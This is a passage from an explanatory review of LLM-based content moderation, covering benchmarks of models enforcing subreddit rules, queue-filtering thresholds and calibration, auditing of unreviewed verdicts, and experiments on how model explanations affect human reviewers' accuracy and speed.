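The model did best when a post contained words associated with a rule. The history forum r/AskHistorians bans "what if" questions, and the model correctly flagged a post asking what Alexander the Great would have conquered had he lived longer. It did worse when a rule depended on what the writer believed. Members of r/changemyview must hold the opinion they ask others to challenge. The model missed a violation in a post that argued running was the best exercise, but attributed that view to a friend and added that the writer had seen better results from weightlifting.

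### Newer models and unwritten rules

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models have also struggled with community rules. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues collected 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages. A model sees a comment with the surrounding discussion and must pick the rule the comment breaks, or answer that it breaks none. Each violation is paired with a permitted comment from the same discussion, so a model that always answered "no rule broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 58% at high reasoning effort. Choosing the exact rule is harder than answering yes or no, so this score is not directly comparable with the accuracy Kumar and colleagues reported. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

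*The Gray Area* tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 24,000 decisions to approve or remove comments from 24 mostly political subreddits. The models received each community's description and rules, but not the thread around the comment. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove"; random guessing would score about 0.50. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored only 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed and 0.51 on cases where they had overruled one another. The researchers treated the last moderator's action as correct, so in disputed cases a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with a different moderator.

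The scores may be low partly because written rules leave out much of what moderators do. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained a separate copy of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on past decisions from each of 97 subreddits. These copies had an average F1 of 0.81. ChatGPT scored 0.70 with only the subreddit's name and 0.68 with the name and rules. On r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but BERT scored 0.82.

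Kim and colleagues point out that about 70% of violations are familiar types such as incivility, hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT recognises without help. For the rest, the official rules often omit the criteria that moderators use. On r/politics, for example, the word "Russian" strongly predicted that moderators would remove a comment, because users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. The mismatch between rules and decisions may also be due to timing, because the comments date from 2016 and 2017 and some of the rules, which the researchers collected through Reddit's interface, may have been newer. The same problem could have lowered the scores that Kumar and colleagues found.

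### Learning from past decisions

If the criteria are in past decisions, a system can look them up. Google's 2024 experiments with retrieved examples had mixed results, as did *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), which tested two decision models, Jev and Laya. Each model received a list of rules, either alone or with the five most similar past decisions. The list of possible answers was the same in both conditions, so that retrieval couldn't help simply by narrowing the choice.

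In tests that drew on PluRule and on Facebook's 41 hate speech policies, retrieving past decisions generally made Jev better at picking the exact rule. Results for Laya were less consistent, and past decisions often changed how readily it flagged posts without making it better at telling violations from permitted posts. A community would have to test retrieval with its own model, and a new community has no past decisions to retrieve.

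For new communities, it may be better to train one model on moderation decisions from many others. *Asking For It* (2025) describes ModQ, a pair of small models trained on decisions from Reddit and from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. ModQ receives a community's full list of rules and picks the one that best fits a comment. It worked on communities and rules absent from its training data, so moderators could try it before they had an archive of their own decisions.

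In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) tested how well a model can learn from a small labelled set. They used two open models, a Llama-family model with 8 billion parameters and a T5-family model with 3 billion, on three English-language tasks. The first task was to sort posts into hateful, offensive and normal, the second was to sort them into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, and the third was to sort implicit hate into six types. The researchers used up to 256 labelled posts per category, which came to 6%, 7% and 57% of the available training data for the three tasks respectively.

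Training began with fine-tuning each model on the labelled posts, with a short explanation for every label. The model then wrote one new explanation supporting the correct label and others supporting the wrong ones. Further training taught it to prefer the explanation for the correct label. In a three-category task, each post gives two comparisons between the correct label's explanation and a wrong label's, which adds training material without more human labelling.

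The table gives F1 averaged across the categories. The fully trained Llama learned from all the labels but without explanations.

| Task | Llama, up to 256 posts per category | Llama, all training data | GPT-5-chat, no examples | GPT-5-chat, examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, offensive or normal | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Explicit, implicit or no hate | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
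| Six types of implicit hate | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Trained on the small labelled set, Llama beat GPT-5-chat on every task, though only narrowly on some. With this training, T5 and Llama reached 86% to 100% of the best score that Nghiem and colleagues recorded for each of the three tasks. The researchers then trained each model on explanations written by the other, which raised T5's score on the first task from 0.62 to 0.66 but did not improve Llama's best results.

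The "6%" doesn't count HateCOT, a general collection of offensive posts with explanations, which both models had trained on before seeing any of the labelled posts. For Llama on the first task, that training raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.58, and the comparisons between explanations raised it to 0.64. A forum enforcing a rule on spoilers is unlikely to find a similar collection. Even 256 examples is a lot for a small community, since moderators who remove one post a day under a rule would need more than eight months to collect that many violations.

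### Filters that users build themselves

Personal filters need far fewer examples. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a method in which a user starts with a rough description of what to catch. The software runs the filter five times on each comment and asks the user to label about 20 comments, favouring those on which the runs disagree, because these are likely to expose gaps in the description. Later, an LLM groups the filter's mistakes by likely cause and suggests edits. The user decides which mistakes matter and which edit to accept.

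For a lab study, Wang and colleagues recruited 16 people, most of them graduate students. Each chose to build a filter for either political hate speech or comments rich in knowledge about food, and labelled 200 real YouTube comments, 100 of which served as the final test. The comparison was a program that rewrote the prompt automatically from the user's labels. After three rounds of changes, average accuracy was 63.8% with the user's guidance and 63.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. Both figures are low for a test in which roughly half the comments were meant to match the filter. (The paper also reports average F1 scores of about 0.75, but these are inconsistent with its precision of about 0.72 and recall of 0.60, because F1 can't exceed the average of the two.)

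All 16 participants still preferred to guide the changes themselves, although they found it mentally demanding. They also rated the guided changes as more effective than the automatic ones. People who check their own filters may therefore believe they have improved them when they have not. However, the test used only 100 comments and may have missed improvements on the mistakes participants cared about most.

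Ten YouTube creators, with from under 500 to over a million subscribers, then used the method on their own channels for three weeks. They built 41 filters, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments they wanted to see, such as questions about life with a spinal cord injury. The study paid participants and required at least one new filter a week, so the number of filters is weak evidence of demand. Six of the ten were interested in continuing, and most of the others had too few comments to need help.

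Labelling examples helped some creators work out what they wanted. One realised that "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences". The filters did poorly when the right decision depended on information outside the comment. One creator wanted to catch attacks on herself, but her filter also caught two viewers insulting each other. Another creator's attempt to remove irrelevant comments largely failed because the model had no information about the video. The service used a GPT-4 model from 2023 and cost an estimated $20 to $30 per creator per week, which the researchers paid.

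### Who controls a community's rules

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that editable prompts may give communities less control than they appear to. A community's prompt is only one of several instructions given to the model. The model developer's instructions take priority over those of the company that builds the moderation tool, which take priority over those of the tool's users. Volunteers who edit a rule are therefore changing a low-ranking instruction, and they may not be able to see the ones that rank above it.

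A model's training can also override local rules. On r/NSFW_GIF, a subreddit for sexual images, Kumar and colleagues found that 68% of GPT-3.5's errors were wrongful flags, often of material that the community exists to share. A community that runs a downloadable model can control the whole prompt, but this solves only part of the problem because the model keeps what it learned in training.

Neumann and colleagues also worry that moderators will reword rules to stop the model from misreading them, until the rules are written for the model instead of the members. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 cited 87% of the rules that forbid something but only 77% of those that tell members what to do, and Kumar and colleagues suggested that moderators might phrase rules as restrictions. "Welcome newcomers" would become "Do not mock newcomers", which is easier to enforce but tells members less about how to behave.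 Moderators could keep the friendly version in public and give the model another, but then members could not read the rule that decides whether their posts stay up. Some moderators may want to keep the prompt secret anyway, to make evasion harder.

Rules also show members how moderators run the community. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that members' views of their community's governance improved when it added a rule, but the effect faded after six months. It recommends teaching members about the rules and asking for their opinions, neither of which happens when a moderator quietly edits a prompt.

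Finally, Neumann and colleagues argue that a community loses expertise if a model takes over the volunteers' work. Volunteers learn what a rule means by applying it to difficult posts, and that experience helps them revise it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist or supplement human decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a removal. Their paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, so it doesn't show how often or how quickly any of this would happen.

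Supporters of LLM moderation can reply that many volunteers are already overwhelmed. *LLM-Mod* gives the example of r/AskReddit, which had 44.7 million members and 33 moderators. Communities have also delegated a great deal to much cruder software. Bots took 44% of the actions in the logs that *The Gray Area* analysed. One keyword filter, meant to enforce a ban on discussing transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren". A prompt in plain English is easier for members to understand than a list of such patterns, and volunteers can correct it more easily, without waiting for an engineer.

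According to Android Authority (2026), Reddit's optional Rules Hub uses LLMs to judge whether a post matches the "intent" of a subreddit's rule, and moderators decide whether the tool flags suspected violations or removes them automatically. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release for later in 2026.

The reply is convincing about workload but less so about control, because volunteers who can edit a prompt may still be unable to tell whether the edit helped. If the model only flagged posts, volunteers would at least see some of its mistakes and keep applying the rules themselves, though they would need to check a sample of the posts it didn't flag. They could then allow automatic removal one rule at a time, starting with rules that moderators rarely dispute, such as those against spam.

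## Dividing the review queue between models and people

Large platforms also have to decide which verdicts to leave to a model, often in queues where most reported posts are harmless. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, the Google study that tested prompts on PaLM 2, describes five ways to divide the work.

### Five arrangements and one score

| Arrangement | What the model does | Error that matters most | Threshold for a violation |
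|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Closes reports about harmless posts | Missing a violation, because no person will see it | Low |
| Fast removal | Removes clear violations or moves them to the front of the queue | Removing a harmless post | High |
| Full automation | Decides every case | Both | A point where both error rates are acceptable, if there is one |
| Second opinion | Rechecks human verdicts | Whichever error the platform wants its reviewers to make less often | High to find violations that people passed, low to find wrongful removals |
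| Help during review | Shows the reviewer relevant words or rules | A misleading hint that the reviewer accepts | Affects only when a hint appears |

A platform can use the same prompt for every arrangement. The Google researchers asked PaLM 2 whether a comment violated a policy and recorded the probability that its next token would be "Yes". By default, a probability above 0.5 counts as a violation, but the platform can move that threshold.

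To set a threshold for filtering, the platform takes posts that people have already judged and finds the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the violations. For fast removal, it finds the lowest threshold above which 95% of posts are violations. If these thresholds were 0.1 and 0.9, the platform would close reports that scored below 0.1, remove posts that scored above 0.9 and send everything in between to people.

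When the model gives a second opinion and confidently disagrees with the reviewer, one or more other reviewers judge the post and the majority decides. If moderation is fully automated, Google advises against sending a user's appeal to the model that made the original decision.

### Results on a simulated queue

Google simulated a separate queue for each of four policies, with violations making up half of each queue. The table shows how much of each queue the larger PaLM 2 model could have handled alone.

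| Policy | Harmless comments filtered at 95% recall | Harmless comments filtered at 99% recall | Violations removed at 95% precision | Violations removed at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 86.6% | 75.1% | 60.6% | Not reachable |
| Violent extremism | 85.8% | 54.5% | 82.5% | 41.5% |
| Harassment | 85.2% | 71.1% | 48.8% | Not reachable |
| Election misinformation | 99.3% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% |

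The filtering figures are shares of the harmless comments, not of the whole queue. For hate speech at 95% recall, the filter would have cleared about 46% of the queue.

Raising recall from 95% to 99% made the filter much less useful for violent extremism. The model was very confident that a few comments labelled as violations were harmless, and catching them required a threshold so low that the filter also sent nearly half of the harmless comments to people. Google suspects that some of these labels were wrong. It gives a similar explanation for hate speech and harassment, where no threshold reached 99% precision. If reviewers had overlooked a violation, the model's correct flag would count as a false positive.

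Precision would also be lower in most real queues, where violations are rarer. If they made up a tenth of the queue, the hate speech threshold set for 95% precision would give about 69%. A platform therefore has to set its removal threshold using posts from the queue where the threshold will apply.

Google concluded that PaLM 2 was better suited to the other arrangements than to full automation. The model was 90% to 98% accurate, but the researchers measured accuracy against human verdicts, so the test could not show whether the model was ever better than the reviewers.

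The model and the human reviewer disagreed on 5,896 of 80,000 verdicts. To find out who was right, the researchers judged 100 of these disagreements for each policy. On hate speech, they sided with the model 49 times and with the reviewer 43 times. They sided with the reviewer more often than with the model on harassment (47 to 43), election misinformation (52 to 43) and violent extremism (50 to 34). In the remaining cases, they lacked the context to decide.

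A reviewer passed a comment containing "nice 88" and a thumbs-up, though 88 is a Nazi reference. The model wrongly flagged conspiracy theories unrelated to elections as election misinformation.

These scores are as rough as those from the researchers' earlier check of Google's labels. But between a third and a half of the disagreements appeared to involve a human mistake, compared with at most 8% of the labels in any group in that check. Rechecking disagreements therefore looks like a good use of reviewers' time, although it misses any mistakes that the model and the reviewer both made.

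### A live queue of user reports

Google next tried filtering on a real queue in "shadow mode", where the model gave verdicts but the platform did not act on them. Over 30 days, the model and the usual reviewers both judged 2,700 reported items in English. About 90% of the reports, which concerned more than 20 policies, were wrong.

The team used one prompt for all the policies and shortened it by making the rules broader. For example, a rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race could become a rule against mentioning a person's race at all. This makes the model flag more harmless posts, but in a filtering system the only consequence is that a reviewer checks them. At 95.1% recall, the model could have removed 41.5% of the queue.

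Google published percentages rather than counts, so the table below is only an illustration. It applies those percentages to 10,000 reports, of which about 1,000 are violations.

| | Dropped by the model | Left for people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,101 | 4,899 | 9,000 |
| Total | 4,150 | 5,850 | 10,000 |

About 16% of the remaining reports were violations, up from 10%. The filter dropped only 46% of the harmless reports, compared with at least 85% in the simulation at similar recall. The broader rules probably explain part of the difference, as does putting so many policies into one prompt, which also lowered accuracy in Google's earlier tests.

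A sample of 2,700 reports would contain about 270 violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 92% to 97%. The model might therefore miss between 30 and 80 of the 1,000 violations.

The 49 missed violations matter most if people could otherwise review every report. If the team has time for only 5,850 reports, it would find up to 951 violations with the filter, compared with about 585 if it picked reports at random. The gain would be smaller on a platform like Facebook, where Meta already prioritises the reports most likely to involve serious harm.

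### Later trials

Platforms have since used newer models on live queues. Meta said in 2025 that LLMs were removing posts from its review queues when "highly confident" that they broke no rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta also raised its thresholds for taking posts down, as Zuckerberg had announced that January, and in some cases required several layers of review, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*. It reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. But it had also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, so the effect of the thresholds alone is unclear.

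Tencent lets posts skip human review when its model is confident that they break the rules or that they don't. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that, in an offline comparison with Tencent's existing system, a new training method increased the share of posts that skipped review and cut labour costs by 15.3%. Because posts skip review based on the model's confidence, that share doesn't measure how often the model was right.

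*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) tested a cascade on live video. In a cascade, cheap models filter out the easy items first. Here, a router discarded 97.5% of the traffic before a larger model ranked the rest. In a controlled comparison covering 12 kinds of violation, the platform took 41% more enforcement actions and precision improved by 19%. These results suggest that the cascade found more violations than the old system, but they don't show how many violations the router discarded.

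### When a model is too sure of itself

All of these systems use the model's confidence to decide which items people review. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. LLMs are often not well calibrated, because the probability of "Yes" is a prediction about the next word in a text, and it can be high even when the verdict is wrong.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose open models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 1,400 items from seven public datasets. All six were overconfident. Hu grouped each model's verdicts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the expected calibration error:

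ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in group *b*, and *N* is the total. The error ranged from 0.126 to 0.368.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce calibration error. Engineers convert each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divide by a constant and convert the result back. With a constant of 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%. The best constants for Hu's models were between 2.7 and 9.0, and they reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But the correction doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so a platform that sends the least confident half to people will send the same posts as before.

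Having people review a model's least confident verdicts helps only if the wrong verdicts are among them. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had almost identical calibration errors, 0.126 and 0.127, but when Hu set aside the least confident half of each model's verdicts, 4.4% of Qwen's remaining verdicts were wrong, compared with 24.7% of OLMo's. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the most accurate safety models had less reliable confidence scores. One of them, Qwen3Guard, had a relatively high rate of wrong verdicts given with over 90% confidence, and reviewers are least likely to see those mistakes.

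Models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can have less useful confidence scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one such model, which checks chatbots' answers, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. That left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A smaller model that gave its verdict directly had more useful scores, and handing over the half of its verdicts it was least confident about reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. The paper suggests using a fast model for the verdict and writing an explanation only when someone needs one.

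Calibration also depends on the mix of posts. Suppose a score of 90% is correct in a test set where half of the posts are violations. The odds that a post with that score is a violation are then 9 to 1. If only 10% of the posts in the live queue are violations, but they are otherwise similar, those odds are divided by nine, so a post with the same score has a 50% chance of being a violation.

### When to ask a person

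With reliable probabilities, a platform can weigh the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake. Suppose a verdict has a probability *q* of being wrong, a mistake costs *m*, and a review costs *c* and is always right. Escalating the verdict costs less on average than accepting it when *q* × *m* is greater than *c*. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the platform should escalate any verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

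In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to estimate that chance from the LLM's token probabilities and the confidence it reported in words. The LLM could also answer that it lacked evidence or that the policy was unclear. This distinction helps decide who should handle the problem, since a senior reviewer can look at a post with missing context but only a policy writer can fix an unclear rule.

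In a test on text with GPT-4o-mini, the method sent 148 of about 900 verdicts to people, while the best method that used a single measure of confidence sent 331. The paper's figures imply that both methods caught about 100 of the 150 wrong verdicts. On videos, the method brought large improvements for some LLMs and none for others.

The researchers assumed that a human review costs about 64% as much as a mistake, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when customers leave. A platform that also counted harm to users would assign mistakes a higher cost and escalate more cases to people. The paper's formula also counts the saving from each caught mistake twice, which favours escalation and inflates the reported financial savings.

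### Auditing verdicts that nobody has reviewed

Appeals do little to catch reports that a model wrongly closes, because the person who wrote the post has no reason to complain. Auditors who recheck only human verdicts won't find these mistakes either. They need separate samples of the reports the model closed, to estimate recall, and of the posts it removed, to estimate precision. Both samples should include the model's most confident verdicts.

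Simple random sampling is inefficient when mistakes are rare. Of the 4,150 dropped reports in the example above, only 49 are violations, so a random sample of 400 would contain about five. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a better method that Pinterest uses to estimate how often users see violating content. Pinterest favours items with many views and high risk scores, but gives every item some chance of selection. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen.

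Auditors could do the same with the dropped reports. Suppose the 1,000 with the highest scores include 40 of the 49 violations, and the other 3,150 include nine. The auditors check 300 reports from the high-scoring group and 100 from the rest. They should find about 12 violations in the high-scoring group. Each stands for 3.3 reports, which gives the correct estimate of 40. In the other group they will usually find none, but if they find one, it stands for 31.5 reports. The estimate is right on average but can jump from one audit to the next, so auditors shouldn't neglect the low-scoring reports. In Pinterest's simulations, moderate weighting by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, while extreme weighting produced an interval almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did.

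Pinterest has an LLM label the sample, which makes daily measurement affordable, but the LLM's mistakes can distort the result. If *θ* is the true share of violations, *r* is the LLM's recall and *f* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, then the measured share is *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). In the example, 1.2% of the dropped reports are violations, but an LLM with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless items would give a figure of 3.0%. To correct this, auditors first need people to check a random part of the same sample to estimate *r* and *f*. They can then subtract *f* from the measured share and divide the result by *r* − *f*.

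Human reviewers should probably not see the model's verdict before making their own. Yang and colleagues warn that an earlier verdict may influence a reviewer, and propose testing this by showing it to one group and hiding it from another. When Meta measures the precision of its enforcement, it sometimes has two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement.

### What is left for reviewers

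Filtering out harmless posts increases how much disturbing material reviewers see, while fast removal of clear violations reduces it. In the example from Google's pilot, a reviewer who handles 200 reports in a shift would see about 20 violations without the filter and 33 with it, because the model takes harmless posts out of the queue and the reviewer handles other reports instead. If the model also removed the 500 clearest violations, the reviewer would see about 17.

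Google's researchers suggest that automatically removing the worst material could improve reviewers' wellbeing, but they did not measure the effect. The clearest violations are not always the most upsetting, so a reviewer may still have to watch a graphic video closely to decide whether it glorifies an attack or documents it.

Most research on moderators' wellbeing has not examined the effect of a model taking over part of the queue. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed 160 moderators at one company about distress, trauma and working conditions. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months. Neither design isolates the model's effect.

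The review *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues reported less distress, while using mental health services had no significant association with distress. This does not prove that the conversations helped, but if they did, cutting teams could remove some of that support. Elton (2026) reports on such cuts in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees described "skeleton teams" at Meta.

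The cases left for people are also harder. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a plan to reduce human review where automation is easy and keep people for "the most sensitive and difficult areas". This will lower reviewers' measured accuracy. Suppose reviewers are right about 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. If 60% of their cases are easy, their overall accuracy is about 91%. When the model takes all the easy cases, it drops to 80%, although the reviewers are no worse at the job. Hard cases also take longer, so speed targets based on the old queue would push reviewers to rush the decisions that most need care.

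It is less clear how losing routine practice affects reviewers' skills. Employees may learn what a rule means by applying it, as has been argued of volunteer moderators, and new reviewers would have fewer simple cases to learn from. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says that its experts will continue to write the policies and to design, train and evaluate the AI. Evaluating a model requires people who can still recognise an ordinary violation. One inexpensive safeguard would be to send reviewers a random share of the reports that the model would have closed, without telling them which reports these are. Reviewers would keep some routine practice, and the platform would get part of its audit sample from the same work.

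## Explanations written for human reviewers

When a model passes a post to a person, the platform can show the reviewer an explanation as well as a score. Kath and colleagues describe LLMs that summarise long comment threads and video transcripts for reviewers and draft explanations based on the policy. This could help reviewers work faster and make fewer mistakes, but it could also persuade them to accept the model's mistakes.

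### Four forms of explanation

The neighbourhood forum post discussed earlier read, "My landlord left a note saying 'Pay by Friday or I'll break your legs.' If he turns up here, he's leaving in an ambulance." If a model flagged it, the reviewer might see an explanation in any of these forms.

| Form | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | The post, with "he's leaving in an ambulance" marked in yellow |
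| Clause | Rule 3: Threatening injury if someone does, or fails to do, something |
| Free-text rationale | "The member quotes the landlord's threat, which rule 4 allows. The last sentence is the member's own and threatens the landlord with injury if he comes back, which breaks rule 3." |
| Summary of context | "The thread is about a rent dispute. The member said earlier that he had given the note to the police. Two neighbours have told him to calm down." |

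A reviewer can check the highlight quickly because the whole post is on the screen, but the highlight may be in the wrong place. If the model had marked "break your legs", the reviewer would have to notice without help that those are the landlord's words. A reviewer given only the clause has to find the offending sentence. The rationale connects the sentence to the rules, but it takes longer to read and, as OpenAI has warned, may be partly invented. The summary could matter most in a hard case, but the reviewer can check it only by opening the thread, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

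### Effects on accuracy and speed

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), the Google researchers who tested PaLM 2, also piloted keyword highlighting on a live English-language review queue. The model gave a verdict and the keywords behind it, and the review screen highlighted those keywords in the post. The researchers compared more than 500 items that volunteer reviewers judged over two weeks using the highlights with more than 500 that the same people had judged in the previous two weeks. According to Google's existing quality checks, recall was 9 percentage points higher with highlights and precision was 11 points higher. Review time did not change significantly.

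The same people worked in both fortnights, so differences between reviewers can't explain the gain, but differences between the fortnights could. For example, the second batch of posts may have been easier, or the reviewers may have received new guidance between the two. Volunteers may also like the tool more than their colleagues would, and people often take extra care when they know someone is testing them. Google could have avoided comparing different fortnights by adding highlights to a random half of the items in the same fortnight, but it would still have learned only about volunteers.

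The pilot's results also don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. A reviewer who sees highlighted words knows that the model suspects a violation, and a plain "flagged" label might have helped just as much. The paper doesn't give the number of violations in each period. If only a tenth of the items were violations, as in the queue's user reports generally, each recall figure would depend on about 50 posts, and a 9-point rise could easily be chance. But the researchers report a probability of less than 0.1% that chance alone would produce such a rise, which suggests there were many more violations.

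In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment with 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on parts of the post. In "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and rotated the posts between conditions.

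| | Rule text | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who looked at them only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Moderators who ignored them | 12% | 8% |

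The moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time, or roughly four and a half minutes per hour of reviewing. The true benefit may be a little larger, because all three moderators who slowed down with tags had used them first, while they were also getting used to posts unlike those they normally see. The rule text probably saved no time because experienced moderators already know the rules, but it might help new moderators more.

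Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. The researchers deliberately included mistakes by making a tenth of the posts harmless and giving wrong explanations for another tenth, which were hateful. Moderators did no worse on these posts with explanations than without them. This is the best evidence that trained reviewers can ignore bad advice, but 90% of the posts were violations, and a queue of user reports may be 90% harmless. A tool that wrongly flagged most posts as violations would be a much harder test of reviewers' judgment.

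People wrote the tags, because the best model for producing them at the time had an F1 of only 53%, and Calabrese and colleagues feared that so many errors would hide the value of a good explanation. The experiment therefore measures how much accurate tags help moderators. The researchers also scored the moderators against labels from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers may have known less about hate speech than the moderators did, so the experiment could have missed an improvement in accuracy like the one Google reported.

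### When the explanation supports a wrong verdict

An LLM can produce a fluent argument for either verdict. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), some with an explanation and some without.

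For tweets that the original dataset labelled as not hateful, the average rating without an explanation was 3.16. It rose to 3.64 with a short argument that the tweet was hateful and fell to 2.73 with a short argument that it was not. For tweets labelled as hateful, a short argument that they were not hateful lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. A short argument that they were hateful made almost no difference, but a longer, step-by-step one raised the average to 4.39.

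Wang and colleagues also converted the ratings into majority verdicts and found that explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets. That figure probably overstates the effect. The researchers counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from that of a group who had seen no explanation, and each verdict came from only three people. The dataset's annotators had disagreed on half the tweets, so some verdicts would have differed between any two groups. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of persuasion.

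When people saw both arguments side by side, the averages were almost the same as when they saw no explanation. But reading both takes time. With step-by-step arguments from GPT-3, the pair averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants did not scroll to the end.

These participants were not moderators. Calabrese and colleagues noted in 2024 that little research with professional moderators had been published, and a newer experiment on the same problem also recruited members of the public. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany use a copy of Facebook's form for reporting illegal posts. Participants had to find the illegal posts in a feed and choose the provision of German law that each one broke, much as a reviewer chooses a policy clause.

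A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
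| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The better format depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *a*, average accuracy is 0.867*a* + 0.460(1 − *a*) with one suggestion and 0.820*a* + 0.740(1 − *a*) with arguments on both sides. The arguments give better results when *a* is below about 0.86. Above that, the single suggestion may have a small advantage, although the difference in accuracy when the AI is right (86.7% versus 82.0%) could be due to chance. The single suggestion is also faster, so a platform with a very accurate model might reasonably choose it for routine posts.

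Wrong suggestions did the most damage when the AI chose a provision similar to the correct one, and the least when the suggestion was irrelevant. Better models may not solve this problem, because they presumably make fewer absurd mistakes and leave reviewers with the plausible ones. The experiment can't show whether the arguments protected people or whether it helped that the form did not select an answer for them. Neither group wrote better reasons for reporting a post than people without AI did.

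Explanations can also help people catch a model's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw an LLM's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, and were better at both accepting correct answers and correcting wrong ones. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. Moderation is similar when the rationale quotes the post and the rule, but less so when the rationale depends on the meaning of a new slur or on earlier posts in the thread.

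### Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model. One remedy is to show the rationale only after recording the reviewer's verdict. None of the experiments above tested this, so its benefit is only a reasonable guess. It would also lose the time that Snapchat's moderators saved by seeing the tags while they read the post.

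The platform could reduce the extra reading by showing a rationale only when the model and the reviewer disagree. In Google's simulated queues, they disagreed on 7.4% of verdicts. But reviewers would soon learn that a rationale means the model disagrees with them, and might defer to the model too easily or stop reading the rationales.

Quality auditors could easily measure over-reliance directly by attaching a wrong rationale to some of the already-judged posts they slip into the queue. If reviewers err on 5% of such posts without a rationale and 15% with a wrong one, the wrong rationale accounts for the 10-point increase. Auditors should include near misses, such as a rationale that cites a real rule but overlooks an exception, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look more independent than they are. They should also measure how much a correct rationale helps on the same posts,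 since the platform might otherwise remove a tool that prevents more mistakes than it causes.

### Testing whether a rationale gives the real reason

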